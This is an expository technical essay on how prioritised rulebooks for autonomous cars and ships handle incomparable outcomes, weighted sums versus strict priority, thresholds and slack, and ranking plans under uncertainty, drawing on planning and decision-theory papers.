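Rulebooks and ranked temporal goals can leave outcomes incomparable, and so can traffic laws. The COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, set out duties between pairs of ships. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship with one vessel overtaking it and another crossing its path. The ship must keep its course and speed for the overtaking vessel and turn to starboard for the crossing one, and it can't do both. The COLREGS put avoiding a collision above these duties, but they don't rank the duties against each other.

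The ship will do something even when its two plans cannot be compared, and the three views treat that choice differently. Some supporters of scalar utility say that the choice reveals a preference, so the ranking was already complete. Supporters of the Pareto front would show both plans to a person and let them pick. Censi and colleagues leave the choice to whoever builds the planner, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little". Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, note that much of the literature assumes complete preferences, and they review the reasons others have given for dropping the assumption.

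The utility theorists are right that if a finished program always chooses trajectory b in the overtaking example, an observer can describe it as ranking b above c. But this doesn't show that anyone judged b to be better. The program may have found b first and kept it because c was not strictly better. Reordering the search would then reverse the apparent preference, even though nobody's views on lane lines had changed.

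Asking a person may work on a ship with several minutes to spare, but not in Wongpiromsarn's highway-merging simulation, where her planner has 50 milliseconds to find each plan. If the builder adds the missing preferences instead, the regulator needs to know that the additions won't overturn any official preference.

### Three changes that keep earlier preferences

Censi and colleagues allow three operations on a rulebook:

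- Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules that had none, such as lane keeping above clearance.
- Aggregation replaces rules of equal rank with one rule that rises strictly with each of them.
- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that every strict preference survives all three. To see why, suppose x is strictly better than y in the original rulebook. Then x does better than y on at least one rule, and for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher rule on which it does better.

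A priority refinement leaves every old strict priority standing, so those gains still count and x is still strictly better.

Aggregation could cause trouble if it gave x a new loss or hid a gain that x needed. If x does worse on the combined rule, it did worse on at least one of the original rules and made up for that with a gain on a higher rule, which also outranks the combined one. If x did better on one of the original rules but does no better on the combined rule, it must have done worse on another of them. x made up for that loss with a gain on a higher rule, which can replace the hidden gain. In both cases x still has a gain, so the two outcomes don't become equally good.

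After augmentation, x may do worse than y on the new rule, but x is still preferred because it does better on an old rule. The new rule ranks too low to make up for any loss on an old one.

Augmentation can break ties, because the new rule may separate two outcomes that scored the same on all the old rules. Lercher and colleagues therefore define a refinement as any change that keeps the strict preferences, whether or not it keeps the ties. They also extend two of the operations. Engineers can aggregate two incomparable rules directly, and the combined rule inherits the priorities of both. Engineers can also attach a whole second rulebook below the first, so a shipping company could place its own ranked aims below the law.

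Augmentation never makes incomparable outcomes comparable. If engineers add a comfort rule at the bottom of the overtaking rulebook, b and c remain incomparable however smooth one of them is, because comfort can't make up for a lane crossing or a lack of clearance. Only a new priority or an aggregation can rank b and c.

### A rule inserted too high

A new rule can reverse an earlier preference unless it ranks below all the existing rules. In the overtaking example, c is strictly better than d because it is a metre shorter and scores the same on every other rule. If d is slightly smoother than c and the manufacturer adds a comfort rule above the length rule, d becomes strictly better than c.

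| Place of the comfort rule | Comparison of c and d |
|---|---|
| above length | d is better |
| equal in rank to length, or incomparable with it | incomparable |
| combined with length in a weighted sum | depends on the weights |
| below length | c is better |

The worst case is adding a new rule at the top, because that rule determines the order of every pair of outcomes that score differently on it, regardless of how the old rulebook ranked them.

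This makes it harder to adapt a rulebook to different countries. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook with regional additions, such as which side of the road to drive on. A rule about the side of the road can't sensibly rank below comfort and path length. If the international version already contains both, the regional authority has to insert its rule above them and lose the guarantee. The method works best when people write the rulebook from the top down, with safety first, national traffic law next and the manufacturer's aims last. Alternatively, the international version could include a rule to drive on the correct side and let each country specify the side.

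### Closing the gap in the overtaking example

Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the lexicographic order b, c, d, a, from best to worst, and ranking clearance first gives c, d, b, a. The two orders agree only that a is the worst and that c is better than d, which are the same four comparisons that the incomplete rulebook makes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a similar idea as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences. It uses a set of utility functions, and an option counts as better only if all the functions agree. On this reading, two outcomes cannot be compared when acceptable rankings disagree about them, and a manufacturer that chooses a refinement settles the comparison by using one of those rankings.

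A priority between two rules applies in every scene, so an engineer who puts lane keeping above clearance to make the car choose b also makes it pass a van with 5 cm to spare rather than put a wheel 1 cm over the line. For a finer choice, the engineer can aggregate the two rules by giving them equal rank, adding lane crossing to twice the lack of clearance, and placing the combined rule between blockage and length. Trajectory b then scores 2 on the combined rule, while c and d score 1, so the ranking is c, d, b, a. With equal weights, b, c and d all score 1, so length decides and the ranking is b, c, d, a. If the violations are graded, the car can also accept a small lane crossing in return for a large gain in clearance.

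*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes every pair of trajectories comparable by sorting the rules into classes of equal rank and putting the classes in a total order. The better of two trajectories is the one whose most important violated rule ranks lower. If those rules are in the same class, the trajectory with the smaller maximum violation is better. A maximum doesn't always rise when one of the scores rises, so it isn't an aggregation in the sense used here. Like the weighted maximum without its tie-breaking term, it can leave a plan tied with one that dominates it, and the planner may then choose the dominated plan.

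### Finding one acceptable plan

When a rulebook leaves some outcomes incomparable, a planner that needs only one acceptable plan can refine the rulebook into a total order and choose the best plan under that order. Because the refinement keeps every strict preference, that plan is also non-dominated in the original rulebook.

Wongpiromsarn uses this to prove that an optimal policy exists even when there are infinitely many to choose from. She assumes that parameters from a closed and bounded set describe the policies, and that each score varies continuously with those parameters. Some policy then achieves the lowest possible score on the top rule, and the parameters of all the policies that achieve it also form a closed and bounded set. Repeating this step for each rule in turn leaves at least one policy. That policy is optimal under the total order, so it is non-dominated in the original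 rulebook.

The argument extends to several ships that each choose their own plan. Lercher and colleagues look for equilibria, which are combinations of plans where no ship has a strictly better plan while the others keep theirs. If a shipping company refines the legal order with its own aims, every equilibrium under the refined preferences is also one under the law, because any strict improvement under the law would still be an improvement. Private aims can therefore only remove equilibria. (That result alone doesn't guarantee that any equilibrium remains.)

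Lercher and colleagues tested their method on seven encounters between two to four vessels. They found that whenever a vessel broke a rule, either it had no manoeuvre that complied or complying would have meant doing worse on a conflicting legal rule of higher or incomparable priority. The ship that has to choose between keeping its course and turning to starboard could defend either choice this way, so the gap in the law gives it some freedom but also makes it harder to blame.

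### What a total order can miss

Every plan that is optimal under a refined order is non-dominated under the original, but if engineers refine the order only by ranking rules, some non-dominated plans may never be optimal. For example, among the three plans with violations of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), the car takes (0, 10) if the first rule has priority and (10, 0) if the second does. These are the only strict rankings of two rules, so no strict ranking selects (6, 6).

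Aggregating the rules can lead the car to choose (6, 6). If the engineer gives the rules equal rank and replaces them with the sum of their squared violations, the plans score 100, 72 and 100, and the car takes the plan with the lowest score. Squaring makes large violations count for more, since increasing a violation from 9 to 10 adds 19 to the score, while increasing it from 0 to 1 adds only 1.

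However, minimising the sum of squares makes the choice depend on the units again. If the engineer measures the second rule in units half as large, the same plans have violations of (0, 20), (6, 12) and (10, 0). Their sums of squares are 400, 180 and 100, so the car takes the last plan. An engineer who wants the moderate compromise has to decide how violations of the two rules compare, which is the judgement that ranking them was supposed to avoid.

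A total order also hides acceptable alternatives. Iowa State University quotes Wongpiromsarn as saying that rulebooks identify all the actions that are optimal under the priorities, not just one. That is true of the incomplete rulebook, under which both b and c are acceptable. A planner that first ranks lane keeping above clearance finds only b. One action is enough for driving, but an investigator who wants to know whether c was also acceptable has to go back to the original rulebook.

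### The drift objection

Gaps also allow a planner to switch from c to b to d, which leaves the car with a longer version of its first plan. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers someone who owns an apple and can't compare it with an orange. They may trade the apple for the orange, and then pay a small sum to trade the orange back for the same apple, which they could have kept for free. Gustafsson considers it irrational to do this knowingly, and he uses the example to argue that rational preferences are complete.

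The money pump works only because two incomparable outcomes can remain incomparable when one is made slightly worse, whereas an agent that was indifferent between them would then prefer the other. Gustafsson points out that incomparability would make no practical difference without this property. If we replaced every indifference with incomparability in preferences that follow expected utility, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

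Rulebooks have gaps of this kind. In the overtaking example, b remains incomparable with a version of c that is a kilometre longer, because length ranks too low to affect the comparison. Swapping between incomparable plans can also worsen violations of more important rules. Suppose a plan violates lane keeping and clearance by (1, 1). The planner may swap it for (3, 0), which is better on clearance, and then swap that for (2, 2), which is better on lane keeping. The last plan is worse than the original on both rules.

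If one rule outranks all the others, the damage from drift is limited, because a plan that violates that rule more is strictly worse, whatever its other scores. A planner that never replaces its current plan with a strictly worse one can't drift towards greater violation of that rule as long as its predictions don't change. The overtaking car may drift to d but never to the blocked trajectory a. In a rulebook with human safety at the top, drift can waste time and bring the car too close to parked vans, but it can't raise the predicted harm to people.

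A planner that compares all the available plans will also reject d while c is still available. It can drift only if it compares each new plan with the current one alone, or if c is no longer possible. A moving car can easily lose an option. Suppose the car starts to pull out for c, then changes to b and steers back into its lane. Half a second later, the only way to cross the line may be the longer path d, which is incomparable with b, so the planner may change again. If it replans 20 times a second, it has 40 chances to switch plans in two seconds.

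Gustafsson argues that the probability of meeting a money pump is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. An engineer, however, needs to know how often the car will waver between options and how much harm that will do, since wavering can be harmful even when nobody is exploiting the car.

Still, the gap permits the bad sequence without requiring it, since the planner could keep b at the last step. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions are not theorems. It calls one assumption in the argument for completeness crucial and likely false. Gustafsson's assumptions include decision-tree separability, which means that what is rational at a given point depends only on what can still happen, not on options already given up. *Money pump arguments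 assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about cyclic preferences, objects that the trader in such examples treats each choice as the last one it will ever make.

*Money-Pump Arguments* lists foresight and sticking to a plan among the influential objections to money-pump arguments. Engineers can write a program that lets its past choices bind it, even if philosophers debate whether a rational person may do so. Engineers need to know which of these two methods works on the road.

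### Stopping the drift

One method is to fix a single refinement before the drive. If the planner uses a total order and never moves to a worse plan, transitivity ensures that a series of swaps can't end with a plan worse than the first. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car takes b and doesn't switch to d. The planner doesn't have to store its past choices, so the method still works if the program restarts. It also adds little work, since Wongpiromsarn's planner already refines the rulebook to make the computation easier.

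The refinement has to stay fixed during a manoeuvre. A car that puts lane keeping first at one moment and clearance first at the next can go from c to b to d, as a car with no refinement can. But different manufacturers can choose different refinements, and one manufacturer can use different ones in Boston and Singapore.

The car now acts on a complete ranking, and a utility theorist may fairly say that this concedes the argument about its behaviour. The regulator's order can still be incomplete, and a court can judge the car by that order without treating the manufacturer's choice between b and c as law.

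Another method is to commit to the current plan and replace it only with a strictly better one. By transitivity, the car then never ends up with a plan worse than one it had before, even if the order is incomplete. The planner only needs to store its current plan. Commitment is easy to justify when two plans are incomparable, because keeping the current one never goes against the car's preferences.

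Committing to a plan doesn't help when the situation changes. If an oncoming car appears, the chosen plan may now lead to a collision, and the planner has to choose again from the remaining plans. Commitment also makes the result depend on which acceptable plan the planner found first, so two identical cars in the same scene could behave differently, which makes testing harder.

In the third method, the planner records the options it has turned down and rejects any option strictly worse than one of them. It can still switch between incomparable plans, and the method could suit a planner that reconsiders a ship's route once an hour.

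Remembering rejected plans works much less well for a car. At 20 plans a second, a minute of driving produces 1,200 rounds of planning, each with many rejected candidates. Most of the old plans start from positions that the car has already left, and their scores rest on outdated predictions. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after the car rejects plan c, the remaining plans may all be worse than c was at that moment, and the memory would then rule out every option. The program would need to work out which rejected plans still count, but it doesn't have time to do so.

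For a planner that recomputes many times a second, the best choice is therefore to fix a refinement in advance and keep the current plan until a strictly better one appears. The refinement prevents drift through incomparable plans, and keeping the current plan stops the car from switching back and forth between plans that tie. Neither prevents switching caused by noisy measurements. If b and c have nearly the same score on an important rule, a small error in the van's estimated position can reverse their order from one computation to the next. An engineer can reduce this switching by requiring a minimum improvement before the car changes its plan, but the rule for switching then no longer follows the preference order exactly.

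## Whether weights can reproduce strict priority, and whether priority should be strict

Most optimisation and learning programs need a single number to minimise, so engineers who want strict priority often give the important rules very large weights in a sum. Whether this works depends mainly on how many different scores a violation can have.

### Scores with a fixed number of levels

Suppose every rule gives a whole-number score from 0 to 1000, and the least important rule has a weight of 1. One level on the rule above it must outweigh everything that the lowest rule can add, which is at most 1000, so a weight of 1001 is enough. One level on the next rule up must outweigh 1000 × 1001 + 1000 = 1,002,000, and 1001² is 1,002,001. The pattern continues, because

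1000 × (1 + 1001 + 1001² + … + 1001ᵏ⁻¹) = 1001ᵏ − 1.

If the weights are powers of 1001, the weighted sum ranks outcomes exactly as the lexicographic order does, because the sum is the list of scores read as the digits of a number in base 1001. On the most important rule where two outcomes differ, the better outcome gains at least that rule's weight, and the lower rules together can offset at most that weight minus 1.

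These weights soon become too large for ordinary arithmetic. Double-precision numbers, the format most programs use for decimals, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. The largest total is about 10¹⁵ with five rules, which fits, but about 10¹⁸ with six. Near 10¹⁸, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 128 apart, so rounding can erase a difference of 50 levels on the least important rule.

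A rulebook with 15 rules, roughly the number in nuTonomy's production software in 2019, needs a top weight of 1001¹⁴, or about 10⁴². If the car violates the top rule by a single level, the weighted sum is so large that neighbouring double-precision numbers are more than 10²⁶ apart. The eight least important rules together add at most about 10²⁴, so rounding almost always erases their effect.

A program can avoid the rounding by using longer whole numbers. It can also compare the lists of scores one rule at a time, without weights, which is enough to pick the best of several finished trajectories. But many planners improve a trajectory through small adjustments, which requires a smooth function whose slope shows which adjustment helps.

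Weights can be smaller if the scores are coarser. If every rule scores only 0 or 1, powers of 2 are enough, and the top weight for 15 rules is 16,384. But a gentle collision then gets the same score as a violent one.

### Scores on a continuous scale

If violations can take any non-negative value, no finite weight reproduces strict priority. Let the more important rule have a weight of M and the other a weight of 1, and compare (0, 1) with (e, 0), where the first number is the violation of the more important rule. The lexicographic order prefers (0, 1) however small e is. The weighted sums are 1 and M × e, so the sum prefers (e, 0) whenever e is smaller than 1/M. Raising M shrinks the range of wrong answers but never removes it. (Debreu's theorem goes further, since it rules out every cost function, not just weighted sums.)

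For a fixed, finite list of candidate plans, some weight M on the top rule always reproduces strict priority. With two rules, M has to exceed the largest difference on the lower rule divided by the smallest non-zero difference on the top rule. But the planner can't calculate this ratio until it has generated the candidates, and two candidates with slightly different scores on the top rule can make it very large.

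An engineer may not care about the remaining errors. Suppose M is a million, the top rule measures lack of clearance in metres and the lower rule measures route length in metres. To shorten the route by one metre, the car would give up at most a thousandth of a millimetre of clearance. To shorten it by 10 km, the car would give up at most a centimetre, which may still be acceptable. The sum then approximates strict priority well enough to use, but only if someone has checked how large violations of the lower rule can get.

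Weights are also harder to use when the ranking of objectives depends on the situation. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, study Markov decision processes in which the designer ranks the objectives and can change the ranking from state to state. In a semi-autonomous car, for example, the top priority might change from travel time to reducing the effort of manual driving when an alert driver becomes tired.

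A weighted sum cannot always reproduce a strict priority ranking, as a four-state example proves. The correct policy in the example is to stay put in every state. In two of the states, a weighted sum gives this result only if the first objective has a weight of exactly 1/3 and ties happen to be resolved in favour of staying. In the other two, the weight must be exactly 2/3, so no single set of weights works for all four states.

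### A reward for each satisfied rule

Two projects, from 2022 and 2024, tried to turn a hierarchy of rules into one smooth objective. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) ranks a trajectory by which rules it satisfies. With three rules there are eight possible ranks. Satisfying all three is best, followed by the first and second, the first and third, only the first, and so on down to none.

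Their reward for N rules, in which higher is better, is

R = the sum, over all rules i, of [aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N].

Here ρᵢ is the rule's margin in signal temporal logic, step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 if not, and a is a number slightly above 2. With three rules and a = 2.01, satisfying them adds about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 to the reward. The largest of these exceeds the other two combined by 2.07. The remaining terms add up to the average margin, which can differ between two trajectories by at most 2.01 because the method keeps every margin between −a/2 and a/2. A trajectory with a better rank therefore always gets a higher reward.

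A step function has no useful slope, so Veer and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1. When a margin is close to 0, the sigmoid preserves the ranking only approximately.

The planner first builds a tree of 7,776 rough trajectories from six combinations of acceleration and steering, and picks the trajectory with the highest reward. It then refines that trajectory with up to ten rounds of gradient-based optimisation. The refinement may end at a local optimum, but the planner solves only two optimisation problems, whereas checking every combination of six rules could take 64.

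In simulation, the planner had six rules to follow on an open road and seven at an intersection. Its mean planning times were about 0.09 and 0.105 seconds, respectively. When a stationary car blocked the lane and there was no room to stop, the simulated car moved into the next lane if there was a gap, and onto the shoulder if there wasn't. If the car was moving slowly enough to stop, it did so and broke only the minimum-speed rule. Veer and colleagues used the same settings in every scenario and gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements, so the tests don't cover prediction errors.

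The reward can rank two plans wrongly when they break the same rules. Suppose both end in a collision and cross a lane line. The first has margins of −0.2 for the collision and −0.9 for the line, and the second has −0.6 and −0.1. Neither earns a bonus, so their ranking depends on their average margins. The second plan ranks higher, with an average of −0.35 against −0.55, even though its collision is worse.

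The ranking is also questionable in an emergency. If every plan ends in a collision, a plan that stays in its lane and crashes violently ranks above one that crosses the line and crashes gently, because it satisfies one more rule. The reward reproduces this ranking correctly, so better weights wouldn't help. To fix this, the ranking would have to account for how badly a plan breaks the top rule.

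### Weights that grow during the search

Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, aim to preserve the degree of violation. They prove that Veer and colleagues' 2022 reward can misorder trajectories that break the same rules, and show a related failure in simulation. In the simulation, a car had just finished overtaking and was still in the oncoming lane, with nothing in its way. Driving in the correct lane ranked above staying in the centre of a lane, but with Veer and colleagues' reward the car continued in the wrong lane because moving back would also have broken the centring rule.

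Their objective, in which lower is better, is

f(x, λ) = λᴺ r₀(x) + λᴺ⁻¹ r₁(x) + … + λ rₙ₋₁(x),

where r₀ is the most important of the N rules and rₙ₋₁ the least. The program raises λ while it searches. For the outcomes (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 0.01λ² and λ, so the objective starts to rank them correctly once λ passes 100. For (0.0001, 0) and (0, 1), λ has to pass 10,000.

As λ increases, each strict preference is eventually reproduced, but any finite λ leaves some pairs in the wrong order. Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that the λ needed for a given problem may be too large to compute with, and they assume that a usable one exists. They also warn of numerical instability. With five rules, a λ of 1000 gives a top weight of 10¹⁵.

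(Their proof has a gap. It requires the ratio of the two scores to approach a limit below 1 whenever one outcome is strictly better. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) the scores are λ² and λ² + λ, and the ratio approaches 1. The better outcome still has the lower score at every λ, and its lead keeps growing, so a definition based on the difference between the scores would repair the claim.)

Penlington and colleagues tried two versions of the method on a five-rule hierarchy. The slower version finds a solution for each value of λ before raising it, and the faster one raises λ after every solver step. In one test, a pedestrian steps into the road and freezes. At 50 km/h the car couldn't stop in time, and with both versions it swerved into the oncoming lane and returned. At 18 km/h it stopped in its lane. The car came closer to the pedestrian with the slower version, which they expected because that version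 satisfies the rulebook better. Leaving more than the required safety distance doesn't improve compliance with the collision rule, so that rule doesn't lead a more exact optimiser to leave extra space.

More recent rulebook work keeps the scores separate. The search method that Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues published in 2026 compares lists of costs, and Wongpiromsarn sees an advantage in rulebooks not requiring engineers to combine their objectives into a single reward or cost. These methods avoid having to find weights, but they still apply the priorities strictly, which isn't always what people want.

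### When a millimetre outranks everything else

Suppose the most important relevant rule requires a car to keep 1.5 m from cyclists, and violations are measured by the shortfall in distance. One plan passes a cyclist at 1.499 m and arrives on time. Another keeps the full 1.5 m but waits behind the cyclist for five minutes. Under strict priority the car waits, because a 1 mm violation of the top rule outweighs any delay. Wray and colleagues call a lexicographic order too rigid because it forbids even a large saving in cost in return for a minimal risk.

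Strict priority can also make the lower rules pointless, because they only decide between plans that tie on the higher rules, and plans rarely tie exactly on a continuous score. This happens in emergencies, and all the time with goals that no plan fully achieves. If an engineer ranks travel time above comfort and measures time exactly, the comfort rule will almost never affect which plan is chosen.

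Rules such as "no collision" cause less trouble, since several plans often score exactly 0 on them. A rulebook therefore needs tolerance most in its middle and lower parts. Some ways of adding tolerance produce a relation that is no longer a pre-order.

### Counting only the excess over a threshold

The simplest method is to ignore violations up to a fixed threshold t and count only the excess:

r′(x) = max(0, r(x) − t).

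r′ also gives each outcome a non-negative number, so it is a rule too. The proof that a rulebook has no cycles still applies, and the outcomes still form a pre-order. With a threshold of 5 cm in the cyclist example, both plans score 0 on clearance and the car takes the faster one. Wongpiromsarn applies the same formula to risk scores because it keeps a planner from over-optimising the top rules and lets the lower ones affect the choice.

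In reinforcement learning, this approach is called thresholded lexicographic ordering. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who needs to arrive within 30 minutes and doesn't care about arriving any sooner.

A threshold removes strict priority only for violations below t. In the cyclist example, a plan that passes 5.1 cm too close still loses to one that waits five minutes. Below t the rule has no influence, so a car might pass 5 cm too close to save a tenth of a second.

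Engineers can soften both effects by using the same measure more than once. For instance, they could rank the rules in this order:

1. lack of clearance beyond 30 cm
2. waiting time beyond ten minutes
3. lack of clearance beyond 5 cm
4. waiting time
5. lack of clearance, counted in full

The car would then get as much as 30 cm too close to avoid waiting more than ten minutes, but only as much as 5 cm too close to avoid a shorter wait. If two plans still tie, it takes the one with more clearance. These ranked rules alone produce a rough trade-off between clearance and time. The engineers have to choose three numbers, each a limit that other people can debate.

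Rounding has a similar effect. If a rule rounds every violation down to a whole number of centimetres, each outcome still gets one score, so the ranking is still a pre-order. Two violations on either side of a boundary, such as 4.9 and 5.1 cm, still count as different. If the violations also have an upper limit, rounding leaves a fixed number of levels, so weights that are powers of 1001 or a smaller base work again.

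Thresholds make learning harder when they apply to a whole drive. Suppose a car has to arrive within 30 minutes and, subject to that limit, minimise discomfort. If it reaches an intersection after 10 minutes, it can take the smooth route, but if it gets there after 25, it may have to hurry. The best action depends on the time already used, so the state has to include that time.

Tercan and Prabhu report that thresholded Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method for such problems, is not guaranteed to find the right policy and can fail to reach the goal. They propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Their program improves the most important objective that is still short of its threshold, while trying not to worsen the more important ones.

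### Treating close scores as ties

If a planner compares two plans directly and treats their scores on a rule as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance, its preferences can form a cycle. Engineers might want such a tolerance when sensors are noisy, since a difference of a few centimetres may only be measurement error.

Take a tolerance of 1 on the more important rule and three outcomes with violations of (0, 2), (0.8, 1) and (1.6, 0).

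- (0.8, 1) beats (0, 2). They differ by only 0.8 on the first rule, so the second rule decides.
- (1.6, 0) beats (0.8, 1) for the same reason.
- (0, 2) beats (1.6, 0), because they differ by 1.6 on the first rule.

For each outcome, another is preferred, so none is non-dominated. Keeping a plan until a strictly better one is found is good practice under a pre-order, but here it could make a planner cycle through the same outcomes forever.

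The tolerance can also cause harm without a cycle. If new plans keep appearing, the planner may move from (0, 10) to (0.8, 9), then to (1.6, 8), and after ten such steps reach (8, 0). Every step looks like an improvement, yet together they raise the violation of the more important rule from 0 to eight times the tolerance, which strict priority would have prevented.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) called this type of preference a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates but, because test scores are unreliable, picks the more experienced one if their IQs differ by less than 3 points. This policy sounds sensible for each pair of candidates, but it can lead the employer to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

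Tversky tested whether people choose this way. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw each probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight who showed signs of the pattern, and each compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

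One student chose the gamble with the higher prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of those between the two extremes. Six of the eight students had intransitive preferences of this kind, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

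Psychologists still dispute these results. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that a corrected version of Tversky's test gave a significant result for only one of the eight students, though newer methods give significant results for three. When they reanalysed Tversky's data together with four replications, a model with intransitive preferences fitted best for two-thirds of the participants whose choices their models could predict.

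The dispute is about how people choose. A planner programmed with a pairwise tolerance applies it exactly, so its preferences will be cyclic whenever three suitable plans are available.

### Slack measured from the best plan

Wray and colleagues allow for small differences in another way. Their planner first finds the best achievable value of the most important objective, then keeps every option that falls short of it by no more than a chosen amount, called the slack. It uses the next objective to choose among those options. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller who will accept a route that takes up to 20% longer than the fastest one.

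Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of ten cities. The simulated car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 mph. For an alert driver, the planner minimised travel time with 10 seconds of slack, to use for picking roads where the car could drive itself. For a tired driver, it minimised fatigue first. In their Boston example, it chose a direct route for the alert driver and a longer but more automated one for the tired driver.

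Slack has to cover a whole journey, so the planner can't spend all of it at every intersection. If each decision may lose at most η and the discount factor is γ, the total loss is at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues keep the total below a slack of δ by setting η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, 10 seconds of slack leaves a tenth of a second for each decision. Tercan and Prabhu think limits this tight are generally too strict to express what users want. They cite other researchers who ignore the limits, which gives up the guarantee but can still work well in practice.

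Slack avoids the cycle because the planner compares every option with the same best value. The best first score among the three outcomes above is 0, so with a slack of 1 the planner keeps (0, 2) and (0.8, 1) and drops (1.6, 0). It then uses the second rule to select (0.8, 1).

The choice now depends on which options are available. If an oncoming car makes (0, 2) impossible, the best first score becomes 0.8, so (1.6, 0) is within the slack and the planner selects it. Removing an option the planner had already rejected has changed its choice from (0.8, 1) to (1.6, 0). No pre-order on outcomes can produce both choices, because the first requires (0.8, 1) to be at least as good as (1.6, 0), the second requires the reverse, and the two don't tie under this method.

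The table shows what each method selects from the three outcomes, with a threshold, tolerance or slack of 1.

| Method | All three available | Without (0, 2) | Based on a pre-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | (0, 2) | (0.8, 1) | yes |
| Fixed threshold | (0.8, 1) | (0.8, 1) | yes |
| Rounding down to whole numbers | (0.8, 1) | (0.8, 1) | yes |
| Pairwise tolerance | none, since each one loses to another | (1.6, 0) | no |
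| Slack from the best option | (0.8, 1) | (1.6, 0) | no |

A fixed threshold is better than slack for safety rules that a regulator publishes. After an accident, an investigator can apply the threshold to the chosen plan and to any alternative a critic suggests. With slack, the investigator would first have to work out the best plan available at the time. Slack on a safety rule is also hard to defend when every plan causes some harm, because it lets the car choose a more harmful plan to serve a less important goal.

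Slack is more useful than a fixed threshold for goals such as travel time, where the acceptable value depends on the circumstances. If a traffic jam means the fastest route takes 50 minutes, a planner with a 30-minute threshold minimises time alone, whereas one with 20% slack can choose a more comfortable route that takes an hour.

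## Comparing plans when outcomes are uncertain

The orders described so far rank finished realisations, but under uncertainty each plan leads to a probability distribution over them. Suppose plan A usually turns out slightly better than plan B but occasionally much worse. A rulebook can rank all the possible realisations without ranking the two plans.

Wongpiromsarn's example of a car passing pedestrians at 15 m/s illustrates the problem. The road has two lanes, the pedestrians are on the pavement 25 m ahead, and the car has four options:

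- hold its speed
- brake gently, at 1 m/s², to make any collision less severe
- brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², which stops it in exactly 25 m
- swerve 1 m out of its lane without slowing, which leaves room to miss anyone who steps out

Pedestrians may read a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so the car's plan affects the chance that someone steps into the road.

| Scenario | Probability | Plans under which someone steps out |
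|---|---|---|
| nobody enters the road | 0.98 | none |
| someone steps out whatever the car does | 0.001 | all four |
| someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.009 | brake gently, brake hard |
| someone crosses if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | brake hard |

The rulebook ranks collisions first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both and are incomparable with each other. The collision score is again the square of the speed at impact.

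| Plan | Collision, if someone steps out | Lane deviation | Slowing the traffic | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Two simple methods that fail

A cautious planner could prefer one plan to another only if the first does better in every scenario. This method never produces a cycle, but it ranks very few pairs of plans. Hard braking beats swerving in all four scenarios, because neither plan causes a collision and only swerving leaves the lane. For each of the other five pairs, the better plan depends on the scenario. Holding speed beats gentle braking in scenarios with a total probability of 0.999, but it loses in the scenario where someone steps out regardless of what the car does, so neither plan is preferred. A realistic simulation may have thousands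 of scenarios, and a single exception among them would leave two plans unranked.

The planner could instead prefer whichever of two plans is more likely to have the better outcome, but these preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three routes have the following delays, in minutes, in three equally likely traffic scenarios.

| Route | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 |
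| B | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Route A beats B in the first two scenarios, B beats C in the first and third, and C beats A in the last two, so the preferred route in each pair is better with probability two-thirds. But every route is equally likely to be delayed by 0, 5 or 10 minutes, so someone who cares only about the delay should consider them equally good.

Counting wins also ignores how much is at stake. In the pedestrian example, holding speed beats each other plan with probability 0.999, and it would still do so if the remaining scenario involved a whole school class.

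### Dropping continuity

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if preferences over uncertain outcomes satisfy certain axioms, plans can be ranked by their expected utility. The axioms rule out strict priorities, which violate continuity, and pairs of outcomes left unranked, which violate completeness.

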